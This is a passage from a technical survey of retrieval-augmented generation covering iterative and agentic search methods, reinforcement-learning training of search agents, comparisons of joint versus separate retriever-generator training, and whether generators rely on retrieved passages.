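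The question shares almost no words or meaning with a passage about Mack Rides, so a retriever that sees only the question is unlikely to rank that passage highly. Better training would help only if the retriever learned from it who built Lost Gravity. But a model that has read the first article can search for "Mack Rides", and with that query even a simple word search will find the right passage.

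### Reasoning and searching in turns

IRCoT, a method from Trivedi and colleagues, builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. IRCoT first retrieves a few paragraphs using the question as the query. The model then writes the next sentence of its reasoning, and the system uses that sentence as the next query and adds the results to the collection. This repeats until the model writes "answer is" or reaches eight steps. The model then writes a new answer using all the collected paragraphs, which are capped at 15.

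IRCoT needs no training, only a few worked examples in the prompt, and it searches with unmodified BM25. Trivedi and colleagues compared it with a single BM25 search that could also return up to 15 paragraphs. With GPT-3 writing the reasoning, IRCoT found a larger share of the marked paragraphs, by 11.3 points on HotpotQA, 22.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 12.5 on MuSiQue. Its answers' F1 scores, which give partial credit for words shared with the reference answer, were higher by 7.1, 13.2 and 7.1 points on the same datasets.

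On a fourth dataset, IIRC, the search's recall of the evidence rose by 21.2 points, but the answers did not improve. GPT-3 did about as well there without retrieval, so it probably already knew much of the material.

IRCoT is still a pipeline under Tang and colleagues' definition. What the model writes shapes each query, but the designer decided that a search follows every sentence, even when the model doesn't need one.

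### Searching when the model is unsure

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023) describes FLARE, which searches only when the model seems to lack a fact. The model drafts its next sentence and keeps it if every token has a high enough probability. Otherwise, the system searches with the draft as the query, and the model rewrites the sentence using the results. A variant prompts the model to write a search command in the middle of its answer whenever it needs information.

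Searching with a draft has an advantage over searching with the question, because the draft is about what the model will write next. If the model drafts "Lost Gravity was built by Mack Rides, a company from Austria" and gives "Austria" a low probability, the draft already contains the name to search for, Mack Rides.

The trigger is less reliable. Tang and colleagues describe this kind of signal as a proxy for knowledge and note that models judge their own knowledge poorly. A model does not trigger a search when it is confidently wrong. It can also trigger an unnecessary search when it gives a word a low probability only because several other words would fit equally well.

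*Self-RAG* (2023) trains the model to make these judgments explicitly by writing special tokens, added to its vocabulary, among the ordinary text. One kind of token marks whether to retrieve, another whether a passage is relevant, and a third whether the passage supports what the model has just written (fully, partly or not at all). A fourth rates how useful the answer is.

According to *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026), which uses Self-RAG as a baseline, a separate critic model inserted these tokens into more than 150,000 training examples, and the generator then learned to predict them like any other token. In use, the generator runs without the critic. It processes up to ten passages in parallel, and its own tokens help to choose which continuation to keep. The generator therefore evaluates its own output by standards it learned from the critic, and if it misreads a passage, it can easily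 mark the misreading as supported.

### Learning from the final answer

Worked examples and inserted tokens show the model how to search well, whereas reinforcement learning needs only questions with known answers. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lets the model reason in text and write a query between two markers. The system then runs the search, inserts the top three passages and lets the model continue. The model can answer at any point but must stop after four actions. If it writes neither a query nor an answer, the system inserts a line telling it to rethink.

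Joint training could not do this directly, because its gradient has to pass from the answer back to the retriever's scores. Here the model writes a query as text, and no gradient passes through a text query to a search engine. Jin and colleagues treat the search engine as part of the environment and train the model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{EM}(a_{\text{pred}},a_{\text{gold}})\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

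The reward EM is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The second term is a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The model gets no reward for searching, finding a good passage or reasoning well.

Training has the model attempt questions many times and makes the successful attempts more probable. GRPO, one of the two algorithms that Jin and colleagues tested, compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose two of five attempts are right. The average reward is 0.4, so each right attempt gets an advantage $A$ of +0.6 and each wrong one −0.4 (GRPO also rescales these numbers). Leaving out the parts that stabilise training, each attempt $y$ then changes the weights in proportion to

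$$A\sum_{t}I(y_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The factor $I(y_t)$ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens that came from the search engine. Without it, a right answer would train the model to reproduce the passages it retrieved, and a wrong answer would train it to avoid writing them, but neither would teach it to search well. Excluding retrieved tokens in this way raised the average exact match of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 34.3% to 43.1% across seven datasets.

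The table compares Search-R1 with other methods that use a model of the same size. All the methods that search use the same retriever and take three passages per search.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 13.4 | 18.3 | 18.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, no search | 29.7 | 24.2 | 27.6 |
| One search, no training | 34.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 |
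| IRCoT | 22.4 | 13.3 | 23.9 |
| Search-R1 | 48.0 | 43.3 | 43.1 |

Search-R1 beat a single search by an average of 16 points on the four multi-hop datasets and 8 on the three others, which fits the argument for repeated searching. IRCoT did worse than a single search here, although it had helped GPT-3. Repeated searching only helps if the model writes good queries, and this smaller model apparently didn't before training.

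The comparison leaves out an important baseline, a generator trained the same way that searches only once. Sun and colleagues' generator of this kind averaged 39.1% with a Qwen model of the same size, about 12 points above a plain pipeline. Their set-up differs from Search-R1's, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a good part of Search-R1's lead comes from learning to read search results. The result also depends on the training algorithm. The 43.1% comes from PPO, which uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. With GRPO, the same model averaged 35.0%.

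*ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar method from the same month, which also trains without any examples of good reasoning.

### Which search deserves the credit

One of Jin and colleagues' test questions is "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?" A model trained without search attributed the fragrance to Beyoncé and answered Houston. Search-R1 looked up the fragrance and found that it is Britney Spears's, then looked up her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It ran a third search, for the location of McComb, Mississippi, before giving the right answer.

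Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as the model checking its conclusion. That may be right, but Search-R1's training gives a single reward for the whole attempt, which is 1 either way, so all three searches get the same credit. In REALM, the weight of each passage's update depends on how much that passage raised the probability of the answer.

Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRag-R1*, prove that when the final answer is right, the update makes every step of the attempt more probable, including any wrong ones. But the proof leaves out the comparison between attempts. If all five attempts in the earlier example include the same pointless search, its updates are +0.6 twice and −0.4 three times, which cancel out. A harmful search will also appear more often in attempts that fail. The final-answer reward is therefore more a noisy signal about individual steps than a consistent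 push towards bad ones. The noise grows with the number of steps, and nothing discourages a harmless but useless search.

AgenticRag-R1 adds rewards for single actions. The model keeps its work in a stack, to which it can add a plan, a thought or a search. It can also remove recent entries to backtrack, or replace them with a summary. Each token of an action earns the reward for the final answer plus

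$$r_{\text{format}}+r_{\text{search}}+r_{\text{memory}}$$

The model earns the format reward by writing the action correctly. A language model acting as judge sets the other two rewards by scoring, from 0 to 1, how relevant the search results are and how sensible each backtrack or summary is. If the action rewards exceed a fixed budget, the system scales them all down, so the model gains nothing by acting more often. Training also discards attempts that carry little information, such as those on questions where every attempt earns about the same low reward.

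In one example, the model has to name the 2012 science fiction film that Peter Berg directed and Jason Snell worked on. The first three searches returned results including an unrelated producer and a Chinese artist. The model backtracked after each one and tried another query, and the fourth search found *Battleship*.

With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, AgenticRag-R1 averaged 33.6 F1 over seven datasets, compared with 30.2 for Search-R1. Without the search and memory rewards, its score fell to 19.9, far below Search-R1, which has no rewards for individual steps. So the step rewards may mainly make up for a difficulty that the larger set of actions creates. The 3.4-point lead is also uncertain, because results in this set-up vary a lot. As Jiang, Fang and colleagues raised the number of allowed steps from 10 to 30, the score on Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-step questions, went from 10.0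 to 31.8, 14.3, 21.4 and then 35.5.

Another problem is that the judge rewards relevant results, but a relevant passage may add nothing to what the model has already read. Tang and colleagues describe other ways to supervise single steps, each with its own weakness. DeepRAG tries out different sequences of search decisions in advance and learns from the best, but it has no labels for decisions it never tried. HiPRAG uses another model to judge whether each search was necessary, and that model can be wrong.

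### Agents in use

Companies can also leave the model as it is and give it better tools. *Introducing Agentic Search*, an August 2026 announcement by the French AI company Mistral, describes five tools that work on top of a customer's existing index. The model can use them to search the collection, open a document, move to a page, read it, and look for a pattern inside it.

In one of Mistral's examples, a user asks for total US defence spending for the calendar months of 1953. A single search returned monthly bulletins that each covered part of the year, which gave the model figures only for January to June. With the new tools, the model searched again, found a February 1954 bulletin with all twelve months in one table, read the page and added the figures to get \$44,463 million.

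In the company's tests of its own product, the share of correct answers on FinanceBench, a set of questions about financial filings, rose from 26.7% with one search to 86%. On OfficeQA Pro, which relies on tables spread over several documents, it rose from 6.3% to 51.9%. Both sets of questions suit repeated searching, and the tests measured whether answers were correct, not how good the citations were.

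Mistral's pattern tool is named after grep, an old Unix command that finds every line matching a string or pattern. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run grep itself, which needs no index, vectors or training. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy PwC, compared grep with vector search on 116 questions about long chat histories. It tested ten combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, runs its tools and returns the results.

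When the harness put the results straight into the model's context, grep scored higher than vector search in all ten combinations. Its lead ranged from under 2 points (two questions) to 23 points (86.2% to 62.9%). When the harness wrote the results to a file for the model to open, vector search scored higher in five of the ten. This change alone lowered the score of Codex with GPT-5.4 and grep from 93.1% to 55.2%. The harness mattered as much as the search method. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep scored 93.1% in Chronos, Sen and colleagues' own harness, and 76.7% in Claude Code.

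The second experiment varied how much irrelevant conversation surrounded the answer. Its largest setting used the full chat histories, as the first experiment did, so the two experiments' scores should roughly agree there.

| Model and harness | Grep, first experiment | Vector, first experiment | Grep, second experiment | Vector, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 93.1 | 83.6 | 89.7 | 92.2 |
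| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 76.7 | 75.0 | 94.0 | 72.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 55.2 | 44.0 | 81.9 | 44.0 |

One grep score differs by 27 points between the experiments, and in Chronos the higher-scoring method changes. Sen and colleagues do not explain the differences. Chronos also gives the model the top 15 vector results before its first search, even in the grep condition, so its grep scores don't measure grep alone. The evidence that harnesses matter is therefore stronger than the evidence that grep is better.

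Sen and colleagues limit their claim to questions like these, whose answers are often exact dates, counts or phrases. *GrepSeek* (2026) provides some further support. It describes an agent trained to search raw text directly, which scored best on five of eight benchmarks, with Search-R1 as its strongest competitor.

Repeated searching weakens the case for dense retrieval. Dense retrieval can match a query for "bad guy" to a passage about a "villain", which a keyword search would miss, but an agent that finds nothing under "bad guy" can search for "villain" next. The agent still has to come up with the right word, and each attempt takes more time and compute.

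### The search engine stays the same

None of this training changes the search engine. IRCoT uses unmodified BM25, and Self-RAG uses an off-the-shelf version of Contriever. Search-R1 trains with a fixed dense retriever, E5, and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and AgenticRag-R1 trains with a fixed Wikipedia search tool. Mistral's tools search whatever index the customer already has. These systems let the model direct its searches but keep the retriever and generator separate. In that respect they are closer to retrieve-then-read than to REALM or OneGen.

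Tang and colleagues found the same in the systems they surveyed in November 2026. An agent chooses what to retrieve from an index it never changes, so its training finds the best way to search that particular index. AutoGraph-R1 instead uses reinforcement learning to improve how a system builds its index, a graph of facts, while the retriever and generator stay frozen. Tang and colleagues know of no system that trains both index building and search.

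*Let Agents Design How They Search* (October 2026) comes closest to it. The method uses feedback from past searches and task rewards to redesign the search tools, the instructions for using them, and extra files derived from the collection. This goes well beyond a fixed search box, but it changes the tools around the text, not a retriever's weights.

Keeping the search engine separate from the model preserves the practical advantages of a pipeline, such as being able to change the model without rebuilding the index. The agent can also use a commercial search engine that only its owner could retrain, and a developer can read every query and result in the log. The drawback is that a retriever that keeps missing a certain kind of passage never learns from those misses, and the model can only learn to phrase its queries to work around them.

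The strongest argument for letting the model direct its own searches is that a designer cannot write the second query in advance, since it depends on what the first search finds. IRCoT's gains in recall support this, as they required no training and IRCoT and the baseline had the same limit on paragraphs. The model can also recover from a bad first query, as in the *Battleship* example, which a pipeline that searches once can't do. In principle it can also search less on easy questions, though rewarding only the final answer doesn't encourage this.

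### Time, tokens and errors

Letting the model direct its own searches can add a lot of time. IRCoT calls the language model once for every sentence of reasoning. Tang and colleagues cite timings from Adaptive-RAG, which sorts questions into three groups. Answering directly took 0.35 seconds per question, searching once 3.08 seconds, and searching repeatedly 27.18 seconds. On questions that need only one search, searching repeatedly took nine times as long as searching once and scored 3.7 F1 points lower.

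Adaptive-RAG's classifier sent 9% of questions to be answered without a search, 53% to a single search and 38% to repeated searching. Questions took about 12 seconds on average, less than half the time of always searching repeatedly but nearly four times that of always searching once. The classifier also needs labelled training data, and it becomes less accurate when the model or the collection changes. A system can instead have the language model decide whether to search, but that takes at least one more pass through the model, which can take longer than the keyword search it might avoid.

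Token use also grows with each search, because each step usually has to read everything found so far. If each search adds 500 tokens and the system rereads all the results every time, four searches require reading 500 + 1,000 + 1,500 + 2,000 = 5,000 tokens of results, ten times as many as one search. Storing intermediate computations avoids much of the rereading, and better tools can avoid some of the searches. Mistral reports that, in its own tests, its tools cut token use by up to a third and the 90th-percentile response time by up to 39.6%.

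Errors also carry over from one step to the next. Trivedi and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the father-in-law of Queen Hyojeong of Korea. Without retrieval, it named the wrong king as her husband and then correctly named that king's father, so its answer was wrong even though the second step was sound. IRCoT identified both her husband and his father correctly. If the first search goes wrong, though, such a loop searches for the wrong name next, and the results will look relevant.

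If each step is right 90% of the time and mistakes are never repaired, two steps are both right 81% of the time, and four steps are all right 66% of the time. Searching again can repair some mistakes, which is why AgenticRag-R1 backtracks. When Jiang, Fang and colleagues removed both the backtracking and the summaries, the average F1 fell from 33.6 to 27.4.

Mistakes are also harder to trace than in a system that searches once, as Pothuru and colleagues found when they planted errors at known steps. *From Intent to Improvement* (2026) says that when a model controls the tools directly, its interpretation of the question gets mixed up with the operations on the index, so errors and repeated runs are hard to compare. In the paper's system, which searches for training datasets, the model interprets the request and fixed code does the indexing, filtering and scoring. This makes the system somewhat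 less flexible, but a developer can reproduce its results.

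## Does joint training give better answers than separate training?

Joint training is the usual remedy for a retriever that does not learn from its retrieval errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a broad survey, presents it as the option for "maximum performance".

In experiments, joint training teaches a retriever without context labels. But when a developer has labels, separate training usually comes within about three points of joint training, and within about one point in the most direct comparison.

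### Early gains

In 2020, RAG's developers tested the effect of joint training by comparing the full system with a version in which they froze the retriever and trained only the generator. They also tested a version that used BM25 in place of the trained retriever. The table gives RAG-Sequence's development-set scores, which are exact match for the first three datasets and accuracy for FEVER, the claim-checking task.

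| Retriever | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31.8 | 44.1 | 36.6 | 75.1 |
| DPR, frozen | 41.2 | 52.1 | 41.8 | 72.9 |
| DPR, question encoder trained with the generator | 44.0 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 74.5 |

Joint training added about three points on each question-answering dataset. RAG-Token gained more, rising from 37.8% to 43.5% on Natural Questions. The frozen retriever is a fair baseline on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, because DPR had already trained on labels from both datasets. But the question encoder got extra training during joint training, and the same amount of extra training on labels might have helped as much. On FEVER, BM25 beat both the frozen and the jointly trained retrievers, probably because the claims are mostly about named people and things.

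Sachan and colleagues found a gain of similar size for their joint method, EMDR². They also built separately trained systems with the same number of weights. EMDR² beat the best of these by 52.5% to 50.4% on the Natural Questions test set, 71.4% to 68.8% on TriviaQA and 48.7% to 46.8% on WebQuestions.

The development-set results for EMDR² allow a closer comparison, because one version started from the same DPR retriever and T5 reader as one of the separate systems. Joint training raised exact match from 47.3% to 50.0% on Natural Questions and from 65.5% to 70.5% on TriviaQA. Better retrieval could explain the whole gain on Natural Questions, where the share of questions with an answer in the top 50 passages rose by 4 points. On TriviaQA that share rose by only 3 points while exact match rose by 5, so either the generator must also have got better at using the passages or the passages must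 have become better evidence.

The gaps are modest. Natural Questions has 3,610 test questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 0.8 points from the choice of questions alone, and part of a two-point lead could be chance. The TriviaQA result is less sensitive to chance because its test set is three times larger.

### How much of a gap is training effort

On Natural Questions, the jointly trained REALM scored 40.4%, slightly below the 41.5% of DPR's separately trained system. Balachandran, Vaswani and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Efficient ways to Improve REALM*, showed that this gap mostly reflected how little fine-tuning REALM had received. REALM was fine-tuned on one 12-gigabyte GPU, one question at a time, with five passages going to the reader.

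Their own run of the original recipe scored 39.4%. Switching to exact search, batches of 16 and ten passages per question raised the score to 42.8%, with no change to the model's design. So whether the joint method beats DPR depends on the training settings. The 3.4-point rise is also larger than EMDR²'s lead on any of the three test sets.

Balachandran and colleagues also tested REALM with its retriever frozen. They retrieved 5,000 passages per question once and never searched again during training.

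| Version of REALM | Exact match, development set |
|---|---|
| Retriever frozen | 33.1 |
| Retriever frozen, reranker added | 35.8 |
| Retriever frozen, reranker and human passage labels added | 37.1 |
| Retriever trained with the reader | 37.9 |
| Retriever trained with the reader, reranker added | 37.4 |

Freezing the retriever lowers the score by 4.8 points, but adding a reranker and some labels recovers all but 0.8 of them. The reranker doesn't help when the retriever is being trained, so reranking and training the retriever seem to fix the same problem. However, the frozen retriever had already been pre-trained jointly with the reader on unlabelled text, so this comparison doesn't fully test separate training.

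Adding human labels of relevant passages to joint training raised the better-trained system's test score by only 0.4 points, from 42.8% to 43.2%, even though annotators sometimes chose better passages than REALM did. For the question "Where did the idea of a unicorn come from?", REALM had retrieved a passage about start-up companies called unicorns, while annotators had marked one about Greek writers on natural history.

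### The most direct comparison

Papers on joint training often include no separately trained baseline. Cao and colleagues argue that separate training is suboptimal because the retriever never improves as the generator learns, but they compare the answers of their method, JSA-RAG, only with those of other joint methods. They also report that training the generator alone for a further round, with the retriever frozen and ten passages joined into one prompt, added between 0.6 and 3.0 points on Natural Questions, which is about as large as the difference between their joint methods.

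Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) compared separate and joint training directly in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They built four pipelines by pairing each of two small retrievers, MiniLM (23 million weights) and MPNet (109 million), with each of two generators, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each pipeline searched 29.9 million chunks of Wikipedia and passed the top five to the generator. They trained for one epoch (a single pass through the training questions) and kept the passage vectors fixed.

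In separate training, the question encoder learned from context labels and the generator learned from passages the untuned retriever found. Joint training used RAG-Sequence or RAG-Token, without labels. A two-phase method also used RAG-Token's objective without labels, but trained the generator first and the question encoder second. The table averages the four pipelines.

| Training | HotpotQA exact match | HotpotQA Recall@5 | HotpotQA hours | PopQA exact match | PopQA Recall@5 | PopQA hours |
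|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 19.1 | 0 | 12.6 | 17.4 | 0 |
| Retriever only | 11.1 | 21.4 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 30.8 | 0.4 |
| Generator only | 28.4 | 19.1 | 23.8 | 32.1 | 17.4 | 2.9 |
| Separate | 29.3 | 21.4 | 27.4 | 40.6 | 30.8 | 3.2 |
| Joint, RAG-Sequence | 29.1 | 24.0 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 32.8 | 7.9 |
| Joint, RAG-Token | 29.5 | 24.3 | 49.3 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 8.0 |
| Two-phase | 30.0 | 25.1 | 61.0 | 41.0 | 33.3 | 9.4 |

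Joint training gave answers about as good as those from separate training. On average, RAG-Token beat separate training by 0.2 points on HotpotQA and 1.0 on PopQA, and it scored higher in five of the eight combinations of pipeline and dataset. On HotpotQA it won by about a point with the larger retriever and lost by 0.5 and 1.1 points with the smaller one. Larger retrievers may learn more from the generator's signal, but two retrievers are too few to tell.

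Joint training found more relevant passages without any labels, but the extra passages hardly improved the answers. On PopQA, adding the separately tuned retriever to the tuned generator raised Recall@5 by 13.4 points and exact match by 8.5, or about 0.6 points of exact match per point of recall. At that rate, RAG-Token's additional 2.3 points of recall should have raised exact match by about 1.5 points, but the actual gain was 1.0. On HotpotQA, the same calculation gives an expected gain of 1.1 points, compared with an actual gain of 0.2. The jointly trained generators were, if anything, slightly worse at using their passages, though the differences are small enough to be noise.

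The two-phase method, which never updates the retriever and the generator at the same time, had the highest recall on both datasets and about the same exact match as the others. The answer provides the signal that trains the retriever, and a developer can supply that signal while training one component at a time.

Some choices in the experiment favour one side or the other. The retriever learned from labels in batches of only eight questions, which gave it few wrong passages to compare. DPR did better with many more, so Lawton and colleagues probably understate what labels can do, as they acknowledge. Separate training also paired the tuned retriever with a generator that had seen only the untuned retriever's passages. But the joint runs used the learning rates, which set the size of each update, from the two-phase runs. Rates chosen for joint training might have worked better.

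### What the training costs

Joint training took 1.8 times as long as separate training on HotpotQA and 2.5 times as long on PopQA. For two-phase training on HotpotQA, the summary table gives 61.0 hours, but the times listed for the four pipelines in the appendix average 37.2 hours. The difference of 23.8 hours is exactly the time it took to train the generator alone. The PopQA figures also differ by the generator's training time, so the appendix probably lists only the second phase. If so, two-phase training is the slowest method.

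These hours cover only the final runs, not the search for learning rates. Lawton and colleagues tried nine learning rates for each component. For an average HotpotQA pipeline, searching for each component's rate separately takes nine runs per component, or about 250 hours. In joint training the two rates can interact, so a full search takes 81 runs, or about 4,000 hours. Joint training can avoid this by borrowing the rates found in a two-phase search, but that search takes about 550 hours.

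They therefore recommend separate training for developers who have context labels, joint training for those who lack labels but already know good learning rates, and the two-phase method for those who have neither.

### A generator that adapts to its reranker

Lawton and colleagues tested only basic pipelines with no reranker. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem*, Song, Long and Chang (2026) trained a reranker and a generator together and left the first-stage retriever unchanged. They were concerned that a generator depends too heavily on the reranker's exact ordering, so one poor document at the top can spoil the answer even when the right document is just below it.

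CoRAG gives the reranker and the generator the same reward: 1 if the answer contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise. To train the reranker, it records how often the answer was right when each document was in the prompt, then teaches the reranker to score the more successful documents higher. Training used only PopQA questions, with one document in the prompt at a time. The scores below are the share of answers that contain the reference, a more lenient measure than exact match. The standard models are an off-the-shelf reranker and Llama-3-8B.

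| Reranker | Generator | PopQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 65.8 | 63.2 |
| From joint training | Standard | 66.3 | 62.5 |
| Standard | From joint training | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| From joint training | From joint training | 71.3 | 72.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the generator. The new reranker barely helps the standard generator, but it improves the generator it was trained with by 1.1 and 2.7 points.

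Song and colleagues then shuffled the documents before the generator read them. On Natural Questions, the score fell by 0.4 points for the jointly trained generator, 1.0 for the standard one, and 3.0 for the one from InstructRAG, a method that trains a model to explain how the documents support its answer. On PopQA, none of the three lost more than 0.4 points, so the evidence that joint training makes a generator less sensitive to ranking comes mainly from one dataset. The jointly trained generator's score still depends on which documents it gets, since returning to the standard reranker lowered it by 2.7 points on Natural Questions.

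A generator that is less sensitive to ranking quality is more robust, but it also weakens the reranker's training signal, because a good ranking then improves the answer only slightly over a poor one. Song and colleagues recognise this trade-off and note that lower sensitivity may also reduce the benefit of improving the reranker later.

These results don't show that joint training beats separate training. Training only the reranker gave 66.2% on PopQA and training only the generator gave 66.5%, but no experiment combined the two separately trained parts. Strangely, training the generator alone added less than one point to the standard system, while the jointly trained generator added more than four with the same standard reranker. The jointly trained generator may have learned from seeing a changing selection of documents, or the generator-only run may have been undertrained, as REALM was.

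The reward also affects citation quality. On ASQA, whose ambiguous questions need answers drawn from several sources, CoRAG's citation precision was 54.9%, against 65.7% for InstructRAG. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between ASQA and the short factual questions in PopQA. But a reward for containing the right string also does nothing to encourage good citation.

### Training the search side of an agent

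Several groups studied this question again in 2026, using agents that search repeatedly. In *CoSearch*, Zeng, Collins and colleagues (2026) kept a dense retriever fixed and added a ranker, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads 50 passages and picks five for the agent. They trained the ranker and the agent together by reinforcement learning. They also trained a ranker on its own, froze it, and trained an agent to use it. This is one of the few direct comparisons of joint and separate training in agentic search. The table gives average F1 over seven datasets, as percentages.

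| Source of the agent's five passages | 7B agent | 3B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever alone | 54.6 | 44.0 |
| Ranker trained separately | 55.3 | 46.0 |
| Ranker trained with the agent | 56.8 | 47.1 |
| Passages containing the answer moved to the top | 62.6 | 55.8 |

Joint training adds 1.5 points for the larger agent and 1.1 for the smaller one. In the last row, the 50 passages are reordered using the known answer, which shows roughly how much a perfect ranker could add. Joint training achieves about a quarter of that gain.

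The ablations for the larger agent help explain the 1.5-point lead. The jointly trained ranker normally gets one reward for ranking passages that contain the answer string near the top and another for the agent's final answer. With only the ranking reward, the system scored 56.0%, keeping about half of its lead over the separate ranker. With only the final-answer reward, it scored 55.2%, no better than with the separate ranker. The lead that remains with only the ranking reward probably comes from training on the queries the agent writes, whereas the separate ranker was trained on MS MARCO and Natural Questions. A separate ranker trained on a log of the agent's queries might do as well, but Zeng and colleagues didn't try one.

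Joint training had a clearer effect on the number of searches. The agent averaged 1.67 searches per question with the jointly trained ranker and 2.62 with the separately trained one. Fewer searches save time in use, though each one still requires a 7-billion-parameter model to read 50 passages.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-R*, trained the retriever and the agent in turns. They first trained an agent with E5, an off-the-shelf retriever. Tuning the retriever on that agent's queries then raised average exact match by about 2.6 points. Retraining the agent with the better retriever added 1.9 points, and tuning the retriever again added 0.9. A third round made results slightly worse. The retriever's training passages had to lead the agent to the right answer and get a high relevance score from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Dropping the relevance score hurt results more than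 dropping the answer check (1.7 points against 1.1), which fits the *CoSearch* ablations.

The finished retriever also worked with agents it had not trained with. It beat E5 by 3.3 points with its own agent and by 2.0 and 2.3 points with two others. Well over half of the gain therefore comes from the retriever being better for agents in general, and a developer could use that retriever without doing any joint training.

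Two other results suggest that training only the retriever or only the language model is often enough. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for History-Aware Dense Retriever in RAG*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) left the language model fixed and trained only the retriever's question encoder, using the F1 score of the final answer as the reward. This improved answers across several pipelines. They chose this approach partly because joint training takes a lot of compute and needs access to the weights of both models. *LatentRAG* (2026), on making agentic retrieval more efficient, reports that its system performed about as well with the retriever frozen as with both parts fine-tuned, for every retriever tested.

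### What would settle it

A decisive experiment would give each method the same computing time, including the time used to search for learning rates. It would also run each method several times, because most of the gaps are small enough that they could arise by chance in a single run. In Lawton and colleagues' experiments on HotpotQA, separate training took 27.4 hours and joint training took about 49. If they had trained the generator a second time, on passages from the tuned retriever, separate training would have taken about 51 hours and the generator would have learned from the kind of passages it later had to read.

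The retrievers also need to be stronger. Even after training, Recall@5 in that comparison was only 25% on HotpotQA and 33% on PopQA. Cao and colleagues started from BGE, a much larger retriever, and joint training with JSA-RAG raised its Recall@10 from 63.7% to 67.3% on Natural Questions and from 36.8% to 71.3% on MS MARCO. A good general retriever can evidently still improve a lot on a particular kind of question, though this comparison lacks a version of BGE tuned on labels.

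All the generators in these comparisons have at most about 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues lacked the computing power to test larger agents and retrievers. Larger models probably have less to gain from better retrieval. In *CoSearch*, moving the right passages to the top added 11.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter agent and 8.0 for the 7-billion one. But joint training's lead over separate training was slightly bigger with the larger agent, so we can't tell from these results how much joint training would help a current large model.

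Comparisons of joint and separate training mostly use Wikipedia questions, for which context labels already exist or are easy to generate. The most useful test would be on a collection without these labels, such as a company's files or a specialist medical archive, because joint training can help most there.

Joint training would also have to beat separate training on labels made by a language model. Cao and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the best of 100 passages for each question to evaluate their retrievers, and developers could make training labels the same way. If the two methods performed equally well on a specialist collection, the choice would depend on whether labelling the passages costs less than the extra training time.

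## Do generators use what was retrieved?

A better retriever improves answers only if the generator uses the passages it receives. In Lawton and colleagues' comparison, jointly trained systems retrieved more relevant passages than separately trained ones, but their answers were hardly different. One possible reason is that the generators were partly answering from parametric memory. We can't tell from the answers alone, because whether an answer is correct, whether a retrieved passage supports it, and whether the model relied on that passage are separate questions.

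*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The table extends this example.

| Retrieved passage | Source of the model's answer | Answer | Correct | Supported | Relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital | The passage | Berlin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
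| Berlin is the capital | Memory | Berlin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Berlin has good nightlife | Memory | Berlin | Yes | No | No |
| Bonn is the capital | The passage | Bonn | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bonn is the capital | Out-of-date memory | Bonn | No | Yes | No |
| Bonn is no longer the capital | A misreading of the passage | Bonn | No | No | Yes |

A user can check an answer against the cited passage and other sources, but can't see whether the model relied on the passage. If the answer came from memory, correcting the passage won't correct the answer. Wallat and colleagues use "citation faithfulness" to mean that the passage supports the answer and the model relied on it. A citation is therefore unfaithful if the model answered "Berlin" from memory and then cited a passage that happens to agree.

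Researchers can test whether a model relies on a retrieved passage by changing the passage and seeing whether the answer changes. This shows which source the model follows when the passage and its memory disagree. It is weaker evidence about the ordinary case, because a model that follows an altered passage might still have answered from memory when the original passage agreed with what it remembered.

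### Two memories in one answer

Lewis and colleagues designed RAG to draw on both the model's parameters and retrieved text. On Natural Questions, it correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A reader that can only copy spans would have scored zero on these questions. The 11.8% is a measured value of $b$, the accuracy when the retriever fails, in the formula for a two-stage pipeline. Knowledge stored in the parameters may not account for all of these correct answers, since a passage can contain clues to an answer without containing the exact words.

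The balance between passages and memory can also shift from one word to the next, as it did when RAG-Token wrote its clue about Hemingway. The weight of a passage $z$ at the token $y_i$ is proportional to

$$p(z\mid x)\,p(y_i\mid x,z,y_{<i})$$

so a passage stands out only if it makes the next token more likely than the other passages do. Suppose the retriever gives two passages equal probabilities, and the token "Sun" has a probability of 0.8 given one passage and 0.2 given the other. Their weights are then 0.8 and 0.2. If the next token, "Also", has a probability of 0.95 given either passage, the weights go back to 0.5 each.

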